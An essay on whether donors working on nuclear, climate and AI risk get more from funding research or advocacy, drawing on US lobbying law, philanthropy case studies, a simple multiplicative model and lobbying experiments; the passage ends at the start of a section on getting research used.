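# What donors have achieved by funding research and by funding advocacy on nuclear, climate and AI risk

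## What donors pay for and how its effect is judged

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is private giving meant to lower the chance of disasters on the scale of whole countries or the entire world, such as nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics and the misuse or failure of advanced artificial intelligence. Each risk has a field, meaning the scientists, policy analysts, officials and campaigners who work on it and the institutions that train and employ them. Governments (and, for AI, a handful of companies) hold most of the power to act. A foundation cannot dismantle a warhead or set an emissions limit, so donors pay for people whose findings, advice or campaigns might lead those with the power to act.

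Donors have a role partly because the beneficiaries are scattered. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) went through a casebook of 100 celebrated foundation projects and asked why the beneficiaries had not paid for each one themselves. Twenty-four projects were research for public use, and a private payer could not have captured most of the benefits. Three involved co-ordination between nations, for example on nuclear weapons. Reducing a catastrophic risk usually involves both research and international co-ordination.

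### The range from research to advocacy

Some donors fund laboratory and field science. Karnofsky credits foundations with leading the way on the research behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries. Donors also fund policy analysis, which is a step closer to government. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported a study panel on US biodefence and believes that the panel's report influenced the 2016 National Defense Authorization Act. A third kind of work is dialogue between experts from opposing countries. The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, with philanthropic funders as their main backers, according to a review by the historian Paul Rubinson that Coefficient Giving summarises.

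Other spending is aimed at the public and politicians. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt describe how the American climate movement spent more than a decade on public education, through media ranging from an Oscar-winning film to children's cartoons. Their example of lobbying comes from health policy. By 2007, supporters of health reform had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots campaigns aimed at key legislators. Teles and Schmitt also count political organising around candidates among the efforts behind the 2010 Affordable Care Act, though it had no direct connection with health care.

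Laboratory work, policy analysis and expert dialogue count as research because they produce knowledge or trained experts. Public campaigns, lobbying and election spending count as advocacy because they are meant to change a decision by government or voters. This boundary is a convention, and Teles and Schmitt put every form of research under advocacy in the longer version of their paper, which BetterEvaluation summarises. The biodefence report shows why someone might do so, since it was research but its funder values it for its effect on a statute.

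### Legal vehicles and lobbying limits

US tax law treats this spending differently according to the kind of organisation that does it.

| Vehicle | Can donors deduct their gifts? | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation (a charity with one main source of money, often a family or company) | Yes | 20% tax on its own lobbying; no grants earmarked for lobbying | No support for candidates |
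| Public charity (a charity with many donors) | Yes | Limited | No support for candidates |
| 501(c)(4) organisation (a "social welfare" non-profit) | No | Unlimited | Allowed, if not its primary activity |
| Super PAC (a political committee) | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no co-ordination with them |

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report for Congress, defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators or by urging the public to do so. A charity that presses an agency over a matter other than legislation is generally not lobbying.

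Private foundations face steep penalties for lobbying, which Congress introduced in 1969. A foundation that spends $1 million on lobbying owes $200,000 in tax, and a manager who knowingly approved the spending may personally owe up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the expenditure in time, it owes a further $1 million.

Public charities have more room to lobby. Those that opt for a numerical test may spend 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly expenditure on lobbying, and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity reaches that limit at a budget of $17 million, so one that spends $100 million a year may spend only 1% of that on lobbying. Appeals to the general public have a separate limit of $250,000. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that less than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the test. Charities that don't choose it must keep lobbying to "no substantial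 part" of their activities. That standard has no fixed threshold, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to advise very little lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) organisation is free of these limits, but donors cannot deduct what they give it, which Aprill (2019), in *Examining the Landscape of 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations*, calls a "tax price". For a donor who deducts at a rate of, say, 35%, giving $1 million to a charity costs $650,000, while giving it to a 501(c)(4) costs the full million. The Supreme Court upheld the distinction in 1983, on the ground that Congress may decline to subsidise lobbying without restricting anyone's speech. It also noted that a group can set up both kinds of organisation, and many advocacy groups do. Super PACs emerged after court rulings that followed the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research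 Service notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections* that the original source of the money can stay hidden.

None of this stops a foundation from supporting groups that lobby. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explains in *General support grants to public charities* that a foundation may give a charity unrestricted money, which the charity may later spend on lobbying if the foundation did not earmark it for that. A grant for a single project may cover the part of the budget that is not lobbying, so a foundation may give up to $800,000 to a $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying. The IRS once wrote to a charity to clear up misconceptions about these rules. A 501(c)(4) is harder for a foundation to support because the grant agreement must expressly forbid lobbying with the money, as the law firm Adler & Colvin explains in *Lobbying Overview for Private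 Foundations*.

"Nonpartisan analysis, study, and research" does not count as lobbying, even when it bears on a pending bill. To qualify, the research must set out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own view. In an IRS example, a foundation gathers evidence on the dangers of pesticides while several state legislatures are considering a ban. Its project does not qualify because it backs the ban without giving readers enough of the facts. A foundation that wants to be safe will therefore favour balanced studies over ones that argue for a side.

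The law lets a large foundation fund research without limit but lobbying only indirectly, and it bars funding for candidates. The fact that most of the money in a field goes to research is therefore no evidence that research works better. The law is only part of the explanation, since many foundations do much less than it allows. Teles and Schmitt add that some foundations fear looking partisan, and more hesitate because advocacy is difficult and its results are hard to assess.

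### Counterfactual and contribution

The effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Nobody observes the counterfactual. In a trial of mosquito nets, researchers can estimate it from villages without nets, but a single act of Congress has no comparison group. Evaluators therefore distinguish attribution, which assigns an outcome (or a stated share of it) to a particular grant, from contribution, the weaker claim that the grant was one of several causes and that one can trace how it helped.

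In the 1980s the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Pew Memorial Trust spent $25 million on 19 local coalitions that brought homeless people into ordinary outpatient care. In 1987 Congress passed the McKinney Act, the first major federal law on homelessness in more than half a century, and wrote the programme into it. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whose study GiveWell presented in *The first case study from our history of philanthropy project* (2014), found it undeniable that the foundations played a part in that inclusion. Activists had been campaigning for federal action since early in the decade. Their campaign opened a policy window (a short period in which a government is ready to act), and the foundations' programme was available as a model. If Soskis is right, there might have been no act without the activists, and the act might have had no such health programme without the foundations.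 Both could then truthfully claim to have been necessary, but adding up their claims would credit them with more than the whole result.

A donor's effect is harder to judge when the law is larger. In *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project*, Soskis (2015) describes an "evaluative paradox" he encountered while studying the Affordable Care Act: the higher the stakes of a law, the more parties work on it, and the less credit any one of them can claim. Nearly everyone he interviewed was fairly sure that philanthropy had mattered, but they found it much harder to say how, or to tie its influence to one initiative or moment.

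Long delays also make a grant's effect harder to judge. The health law followed decades of work, including a prominent failure in the early 1990s, and a grant that looked wasted in 1995 may have mattered in 2010. Soskis sees a bias in the literature towards advocacy groups that join the final push, whose claims can overshadow the funders who supported the earlier work. Karnofsky's reading of the casebook suggests a bias in the other direction. The achievements that impressed him most were concentrated in health care and research, particularly medical research. He thought this was partly because they are unusually tangible, since a drug is easier to identify than a shift in opinion. A donor who relies on well-known successes could therefore overrate late advocacy and laboratory science, and underrate the policy analysis that lies between them.

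Most people who report on results have a stake in them, since grantees want their next grant and programme staff want to have chosen well. Karnofsky found that the casebook credited foundations too readily. For example, it implicitly credited the Rockefeller Foundation's population studies with the later slowing of population growth. Open Philanthropy's statement about its biodefence panel may well be true, but it is also a funder's belief about its own grant.

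### Teles and Schmitt on evaluating advocacy

Foundations have good tools for judging services such as job training, including controlled experiments and the copying of proven models. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt argue that these tools are almost useless for advocacy because of how politics works.

A food bank makes visible progress every day, while a cause can go nowhere for years and then advance suddenly. Interim goals can also mislead, because a modest early law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or it may rouse the opposition. Tactics can lose their effect as others copy or counter them. Flooding Congress with telephone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but it became nearly worthless once everyone did it. "Best practices" make more sense for services than for campaigns, because a job-training method that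 worked in one city does not face an opponent who studies it and devises a counter.

Luck can also decide whether a campaign succeeds. Teles and Schmitt compare the health campaign with the campaign for a national cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. Both were long and well funded, and both had worked to win over business. Congress passed the health bill in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". In a later interview for the consultancy Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. He said advocates need a bullet ready, but the spin decides nearly everything, so people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

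Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge their whole portfolio of grants over the longest feasible period, and judge organisations by their ability to adapt, not by whether they won a given campaign. They also advise funders to ask whether a reform lasted. Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide gained support that protected them, whereas the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone. Their ideal evaluator resembles an intelligence analyst, who knows the people involved and can weigh what each of them says.

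Staff of the Walton Family Foundation disagreed. Holley, Carr and King describe its grants to the New Teacher Project, an education non-profit whose 2009 report on teacher evaluation the US education secretary quoted in a speech. They took the quotation as clear, objective evidence of impact. For a later report, they agreed measures with the grantee in advance, including media coverage and downloads. Quotations, media coverage and downloads are easy to verify, but they measure attention, and Teles gives downloads as an example of a "vanity metric". These measures do not show whether the secretary already held the view he quoted the report to support, or whether any school district changed its policy because of the report.

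One advantage of the Walton approach is that grantees must define success beforehand, which makes it harder to redefine later. Trained judgement has no comparable check, and an evaluator close enough to a network to understand it may also share its mistaken beliefs. Portfolios work less well for catastrophic risk, because luck averages out only over many bets, and a donor working on nuclear weapons may see only two or three decisive moments in a lifetime.

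### The commissioned case studies

Historical case studies aim to provide better evidence than self-reports, though they are not experiments. Karnofsky had complained that the casebook contained no failures and no dissenting views. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, began consulting Soskis in early 2013. The work later passed to Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell set up with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

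Soskis aimed to write as detailed a narrative as possible, to find the mechanisms and relationships through which money had an effect, and to consider throughout what would have happened without it. The study of the Affordable Care Act starts with one funder, Atlantic Philanthropies, and the advocacy group it supported, Health Care for America Now!, then works outwards to other funders and back over several decades of research and advocacy. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine commissioned case studies by four historians, along with literature reviews and an internal review of the first study.

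The method can correct an overly favourable account. GiveWell had repeatedly seen the homelessness programme presented as one of philanthropy's most clear-cut successes, but the detailed history made the foundations' impact look smaller than the casebook had. The method can also support a stronger claim when fewer others are working on the issue. Tamara Mann Tweel found that the Pew Charitable Trusts played a central part in a 2012 law on drug supply chain safety, although industry partners, regulators and politicians helped. On marriage equality, a far larger cause, Soskis judged philanthropic support significant but closely tied to broader cultural and political shifts.

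Soskis chose initiatives "noted for their claims to high impact", so the collection can show how a success came about but not how often similar efforts fail. A funder spending $10 million on a campaign needs to know the failure rate at least as much. Much of the evidence on recent cases also comes from interviews with participants, who have reputations to protect, and the historians' client is a funder with an interest in what philanthropy can do. Soskis discloses that he is a paid consultant, and his first study was not flattering to foundations, but an independent body might have chosen different cases.

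The nine studies are also limited as evidence here because most deal with health, poverty or think tanks. Only Rubinson's, on nuclear non-proliferation and threat reduction, concerns a catastrophic risk. The funder also commissioned literature reviews on how climate change became a governance issue and on the Nunn–Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to secure Soviet weapons.

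## How the type of bottleneck changes the return on a dollar

Case histories like those of Soskis and Rubinson explain past successes, but a donor with $10 million to give has to guess what the next grant will do. Its effect depends on what the field lacks at the time. Another technical study adds little when engineers already know how to secure a stockpile but no government will pay for it, and a campaign adds little when ministers are ready to act but nobody can tell them what would work. A short, simplified model gives a sense of how large these differences can be. It helps to organise the argument but is not a finding, and its numbers are illustrative.

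### Three chances multiplied together

A protective measure helps only if somebody knows how to make it work, a government adopts it, and it is still in force when the danger comes. Let K be the chance that a workable measure is known, A the chance that a government adopts it, and D the chance that it lasts. The chance P that the protection is in place when people need it is then

P = K × A × D

Because the chances multiply, one small factor makes the product small. If K is 0.9, A is 0.1 and D is 0.7, P is only 0.063, even though the experts have nearly finished their work.

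A donor cares about the marginal return, the extra risk reduction that the next dollar buys. Let K′ be the amount that an extra $10 million of research adds to K, and A′ the amount that an extra $10 million of advocacy adds to A. The gain in P is that amount multiplied by the two factors that the money did not touch:

- return on research = A × D × K′
- return on advocacy = K × D × A′

The value of research therefore depends on the prospects for adoption, and the value of advocacy depends on how much people already know.

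Suppose D is 0.7 in two fields. In the first, K is 0.9 and A is 0.1, so experts know what to do but governments are not doing it. If $10 million would add 0.05 to K or 0.02 to A, spending it on research raises P by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0035. Spending it on advocacy raises P by 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0126, more than three times as much, even though the money moves A less than K. In the second field, K is 0.1 and A is 0.6, and $10 million would add 0.02 to either. Research then raises P by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0084, and advocacy raises it by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0014, a sixth as much.

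D multiplies both returns, so it affects whether the problem is worth funding but not the choice between research and advocacy. The better buy is whichever raises its own factor by the larger percentage. In the first field, research raises K by about 6% and advocacy raises A by 20%, so advocacy is the better buy. Research would overtake it only if advocacy added less than 0.0056 to A, little more than a quarter of the assumed increase.

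The bottleneck shifts as funding relieves it. If each further $10 million of advocacy in the first field kept adding 0.02 to A, the returns on research and advocacy would be equal once A reached 0.36, after $130 million. A large funder could reach that point within one programme and should then start dividing its money between the two.

Donors can also fund durability, for example by defending a law against repeal or monitoring whether agencies carry it out. The return on this funding is K × A × D′. In the first field, a grant that added 0.02 to D would yield only 0.0018, because there is hardly any adopted policy to protect. Where governments readily adopt measures and then drop them (K at 0.9, A at 0.8, D at 0.3), a grant that adds 0.02 yields 0.0144 if spent on durability, 0.0054 if spent on advocacy and 0.0048 if spent on research.

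Donors may not know which kind of field they are in. A donor who thinks the two original cases are equally likely should expect a gain of about 0.0070 from advocacy and 0.0060 from research. Finding out before choosing would raise the expected gain to 0.0105, 50% more than from advocacy. Spending a modest sum to ask officials whether they lack a proposal or lack votes could therefore be worthwhile.

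### Earlier frameworks

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, usually compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from an extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar.

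Tractability times neglectedness gives K′ or A′. The importance of research is A × D times the value of the protection, so it changes with the chance of adoption. A donor who scores a line of research once and keeps the score for a decade will miss changes in its importance.

Neglectedness can mislead for the same reason. If research on some risk gets $500 million a year and advocacy gets $20 million, an extra dollar increases advocacy funding by a percentage 25 times as large as it would increase research funding. If the two were equally tractable, A′ would be 25 times K′. Research would still be the better use of the dollar if K were 0.02 and A were 0.6.

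The framework also assumes diminishing returns. One essay, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the counterexample of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each load costs about the same to haul away however many have already gone. How neglected such a problem is doesn't indicate how much good another dollar would do. Advocacy can have increasing returns, since a campaign with only enough money to win over five of the fifteen senators it needs may change nothing. In that case, the first dollars into a neglected campaign are the least productive.

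A fuller model of the choice between research and advocacy comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. They imagine a single funder who divides money between research, influence over how AGI is developed (from personal contacts to passing policy) and savings. Research and influence build up as stocks, R and I, and combine into a quantity called preparedness:

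S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ sets the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how easily one stock can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the stocks add up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a product, as in K × A × D, and when ρ is very negative, only the scarcer stock affects the result. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

Under their main assumptions, Cook and Corlouer found that the best plan split the money about equally between research and influence. When they made the two perfect substitutes, nearly all of it went to research, which was cheaper on their inputs. When they made them very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly on influence, because the field already had much more research. The best pace of spending also depended on wealth because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with a tenth of the assumed budget did better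 to save until it could afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The two expect the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research others would have paid for. The model is better evidence for how the best split changes with the bottleneck than for an equal split.

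### Policy windows and stored research

So far A has been a fixed probability, but governments' readiness to act comes and goes. The standard account of this is John Kingdon's 1984 book, which describes three "streams" that run largely independently. Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants in US federal policymaking, mainly on health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, summarises the streams as the recognition of problems, the development of proposals and the political climate. Major change becomes possible when the three meet during a brief policy window, which a crisis or an election may open.

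Policy proposals take years or decades to mature, while experts criticise and revise them and officials get used to them. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) centres its advice on Kingdon's warning that once a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) begins with a policy analyst's remark to Kingdon that advocates are like "surfers waiting for the big wave". If Kingdon is right, a donor who waits to fund research until ministers ask for it will be too late.

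Research done early may go stale before anyone can use it, however. Suppose windows open at random, at an average rate of p a year, and ideas lose value at a rate of d a year. The likelihood that the next window opens t years from now is proportional to p·e^(−pt), and by then an idea keeps e^(−dt) of its value. Multiplying these and adding up over all possible waiting times gives the share of value that stored research keeps on average:

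p / (p + d)

If a policy window opens on average once a decade (p = 0.1) and ideas lose 5% of their value each year (d = 0.05), stored research keeps 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, of its value.

Cook and Corlouer guess that influence decays at 25% a year, halving in 2.8 years, because the companies a funder influences may lose ground to others. For research they guess 3% a year. They reasoned that between 1% and 30% of the work on 2022 language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050, which implies a rate between 3% and 12%. The table uses the formula with these rates and the 5% from the example.

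| Yearly loss of value | Window every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (their guess for research) | 63% | 77% | 94% |
| 5% (the example above) | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 12% (fast-ageing research) | 29% | 45% | 81% |
| 25% (their guess for influence) | 17% | 29% | 67% |

If these rates are roughly right, a donor who expects a long wait should favour research and put more into advocacy as a window approaches. The advantage of research shrinks if its subject changes fast, as it does in AI. Influence could also last longer than the table implies if the money builds an organisation and not just contacts at particular companies.

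The formula also assumes that advocates can use the first window that opens. If they can use only one in four, the effective rate falls from 0.1 to 0.025, and research that loses 5% a year keeps a third of its value instead of two thirds. A group that can use more windows therefore makes the stored research worth more. The event that opens a window may also undermine the proposals prepared for it. Cairney cites Peter Hall's work on Britain, where a crisis deep enough to change policymakers' whole outlook made the old ideas and their proponents irrelevant.

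Donors can plan for some windows, since a study of Canadian politics by Michael Howlett, which Cairney also cites, suggests that elections are their most frequent source. Knowing the timing could help a donor considerably. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), which extends the AGI model, found that a funder who wrongly expected a medium wait gained 40% by learning that the wait was short and changing its spending. The gain from the opposite correction was 20%.

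Advocates can also help open policy windows. Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster or crisis does not open one automatically, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Cairney's review suggests that individuals have more influence on timing in small arenas, such as a Canadian town's emergency planning, than in Washington. In these smaller arenas, advocacy raises p as well as A.

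Last-minute spending was more effective in the AGI model than Kingdon's account suggests. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder spends a tenth of its money in six months. This raised their measure of success by 36%. However, they assumed that money turns into research and influence within months. That may be true of hiring engineers, but it seems unrealistic for legislative proposals, which develop slowly.

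Kingdon's framework is popular, but it doesn't give a reliable value for p. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, of which 334 applied it. They acknowledge the criticism that many applications don't define or measure the framework's main concepts consistently.

### When a campaign provokes opposition

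The return on advocacy above leaves out any response from opponents. A campaign backfires when the spending it provokes does more harm than the campaign does good. Suppose a $10 million campaign in the first field raises A by 0.02, and opponents respond by spending $15 million, which lowers A by 0.015 per $10 million, or 0.0225 in total. A ends up 0.0025 lower than it would have been without the campaign, and P falls by about 0.0016.

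Opposition can change the donor's choice well before that point. If the opponents spent only $10 million, the campaign would still raise A by 0.005, but it would raise P by 0.0032, just less than the 0.0035 from research. Opponents may also stay organised after the vote and work for repeal. If they cut D from 0.7 to 0.6, a campaign that faced no other resistance would raise P by 0.0018 instead of 0.0126.

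Some advocates try to avoid a fight. Signé describes tactics such as keeping opponents out of the process and advancing a proposal in small steps, so that decision-makers commit themselves before they see its full scope. These tactics may reduce how much opponents spend in response. They could also make a measure less durable, because groups that had no say in it have little reason to defend it later.

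### Where the model fails

Research can also win votes, which adds to its return. In the first field, $10 million of research would have to add about 0.0144 to A, on top of its effect on K, to match the campaign. That is nearly three quarters of what the campaign adds to A, which seems a lot to expect from a study, though a striking result published at the right time might do it. Cairney stresses that advocates of tobacco control, often held up as a triumph of evidence, also used emotional appeals about children and recast smoking as an epidemic.

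Advocacy can also win funding for research. Suppose that in the second field, a $10 million campaign has some chance of securing a $100 million government research programme that is half as productive per dollar as a private grant. The programme would add 0.1 to K and 0.042 to P, so the campaign would match $10 million of direct research if it had a one in five chance of success. Governments and companies hold most of the world's research money, so this route could matter more than the basic model implies.

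These effects are a reason to fund both kinds of work together. The Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluation based on theories of the policy process* describes how the David and Lucile Packard Foundation did so for preschool education in California, paying for research on the problem, the development of proposals and efforts to engage influential groups. It argues that research is more likely to move an issue up the agenda when combined with advocacy. This argument rests on Kingdon's theory, not on a comparison of programmes. The guide also says that two of Kingdon's three streams may be enough to get an issue onto the agenda. If so, a strict product is too pessimistic about the early stages of a campaign.

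Signé reports a model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that divides adoption into getting a proposal onto the agenda and getting a decision on it, where vetoes and party numbers matter. If the chance of reaching the agenda is 0.5 and the chance of then being adopted is 0.2, the overall chance of adoption, A, is 0.1. A campaign that adds 0.1 to the chance of reaching the agenda raises A to 0.12, while one that adds 0.1 to the chance at the decision stage raises it to 0.15. Publicity to get a proposal onto the agenda and lobbying for its adoption can therefore have quite different returns in the same field.

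A more serious fault is that the model treats an unworkable law as harmless. Such a law may use up political will, the danger that Teles and Schmitt saw in modest early laws. In the second field, where K is 0.1, nine out of ten successful campaigns would produce an unworkable law. If each of those laws did more than a ninth as much harm as a workable law does good, advocacy would do more harm than good on average, even with no opposition. Cairney gives a mild example from British policy on preventing social problems, where ministers were enthusiastic but often adopted solutions too vague to carry out.

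The figures for K′ and A′ are also averages, and a few successes may account for most of each. The 0.02 that a campaign adds to A in the first field could be the average of 40 campaigns, one of which raises A from 0.1 to 0.9 while the rest achieve nothing. Cook and Corlouer assume that the most productive fifth of research spending accounts for about 60% of the growth in research, and their figure for influence implies more than 70%. These are guesses again, but Teles and Schmitt had similar reasons for judging advocacy by whole portfolios.

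Part of the difficulty with research is that nobody knows beforehand how hard a problem is. In a series of posts on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt measures the value of such work against what would have happened without it. If others would have found the answer five years later, the grant buys only those five years of use.

K′ and A′ are very hard to learn from experience because successes are rare. A donor who funds five campaigns, each with a one-in-40 chance of success, has an 88% chance of seeing none succeed. A donor who funds 40 still has a 36% chance of seeing none succeed, or 60% if the true odds are half as good. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence about whether the strategy was sound. Studying only a famous victory is also misleading, because it would lead someone to value a campaign at 0.8 when the average is 0.02.

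## What controlled studies show about lobbying and about getting research used

The model's figure for A′, the amount that $10 million of advocacy adds to the chance of adoption, was an assumption. Political scientists and economists have measured some of what it depends on, including how often lobbying campaigns succeed, how much difference extra money makes and whether officials act on research they receive. Most of their cases are modest, such as student aid, smoke-free workplaces and reminder letters to taxpayers, and some of the best evidence is observational.

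### How often the status quo wins

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled lobbyists' work at random to avoid studying only famous fights. They drew organisations from US federal disclosure reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a staff lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified who was on each side, and followed every issue for four years.

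Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed after four years, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13. On 62 issues, lobbying had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it, so those campaigns lasted at least six years. A donor who makes a two-year grant to a campaign will therefore usually see no policy change by the time the grant ends.

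The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, considered 40% an impressive rate given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. But that rate overstates the chances of any one campaign, because on 22 issues rival sides wanted different changes. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) counted more strictly, tracing 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007–2008 even when they moved from bill to bill. Congress enacted 45 of them (8.4%), and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber. The 8.4% rate is close to the 0.1 that the model assumed for a field where experts know what to do and governments are not doing it.

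The president's position made a large difference in the sample of 98 issues. With other factors held at typical values, Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting some of it within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. On the 12 issues where the administration itself pushed for change, significant change followed within two years on seven. These are small numbers, and presidents may choose fights they expect to win, but the results suggest that the chance of adoption depends heavily on who holds office.

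### What lobbying money buys

Baumgartner and colleagues compared sides on 64 issues and found that the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won 47%. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

One reason is that rich and poor groups often share a side. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign against a tax on phone calls and recruited consumer groups to represent it in public. Another is that well-funded sides tend to face well-funded opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 where the side seeking change had the advantage, and on one of the seven where defenders of existing policy had it. A side seeking change had an estimated 17% chance of success within two years if it was at the 20th percentile in relative resources, and a 32% chance if it was at the 80th.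 After four years, the researchers could detect no effect of resources.

Money may still help a side win, even though the link between the two is weak. Groups decide how much to spend after judging how hard the fight will be, so heavy spending may be a sign of a difficult cause. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying, and a group that has already won needs only to prevent change. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) draws on the political scientist Martin Gilens to offer another explanation: a few powerful groups influence policy, while the total spending on each side cancels out. But Baumgartner and colleagues had tested *Fortune* magazine's list of Washington's 25 most powerful lobbies and found that having more of them on a side did not help it win.

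Kang modeled lobbying as a contest to account for strategic spending. In the model, four industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each choose how much to spend on each proposal, knowing that the others may respond. Disclosure reports give only each group's total spending, so she inferred how much went to each proposal by assuming that groups spend on it until another dollar would bring in no more than a dollar's benefit.

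Her estimates imply that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. A coalition would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points, even if nobody else lobbied. Opposing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effect. Yet the average return was between 137% and 152%, because a typical proposal was worth more than $500 million to the group concerned. A 1.2-point change in the chance of winning $500 million is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million minimum cost.

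These returns depend on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out environmental groups and covers only proposals that are already in a bill. In an article for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) notes that interest groups' presence in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda altogether, an effect her estimates would miss. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports a much bigger lobbying effect, of up to 12 points, for one very large measure, the 2009 Waxman–Markey climate bill.

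### Experiments on legislators

Experiments avoid the problem of strategic spending because the legislators who hear from a campaign are chosen at random. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran one with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Supporters e-mailed a randomly chosen set of state legislators, and Bergan compared their votes with those of the rest. In a 2023 interview with MSUToday, the university's news site, he recalled that the messages raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, with an average of about three e-mails per legislator.

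Bergan and Rick Cole later tested telephone calls in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call from a constituent were 11% to 12% more likely to support the bill. The effect did not depend on party or how competitive the district was. In both states, the people who called or wrote were constituents, who can vote a legislator out.

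Professional persuasion did worse in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In a Southern state, a citizen advocate and former legislative intern briefed randomly chosen members in person on bills to help veterans. The briefings did not make them more likely to cosponsor the bills. In a Northern state, a college's lobbyist e-mailed research on student aid and building grants to about 200 legislators in two successive years, and the president of a trade association for colleges sent a similar message in the fourth experiment. The researchers measured tweets of support in these three experiments and found no increase.

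The null results are weaker evidence against lobbying than they look. In the fourth experiment no legislator tweeted, whether contacted or not, so the experiment could hardly have distinguished an effective message from an ineffective one. The researchers designed the e-mail experiments to detect effects of around 12 points, the size an earlier trial of lobbying had found. An effect of one point, which Kang estimates for a $3 million campaign, would have been too small to detect. Camp and colleagues also point out that they intervened late, when the content of the bills was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence over which proposals enter a bill.

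Money can also help a group get meetings with officials. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe working with a group that sought meetings with 191 congressional offices about an environmental bill. All the members who would attend were political donors, mostly small ones, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. The experiment did not test whether a meeting changed anyone's vote. It also suggests a drawback for philanthropists of relying on charities, which are not allowed to give to candidates and so cannot gain access this way.

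A campaign must also persuade its own supporters to act. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for an American education campaign group, describes e-mail experiments on climate change by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, covering about 101,000 people. Compared with a standard message, warnings that climate change threatened people's health or food made recipients more concerned but reduced petition signatures by 13% and 15% respectively. Levine and Kline thought the warnings made people anxious about their own resources and less willing to give time to a cause. If this holds for other disasters, campaigners who choose the most alarming message because it polls best may lose volunteers.

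### Getting research used

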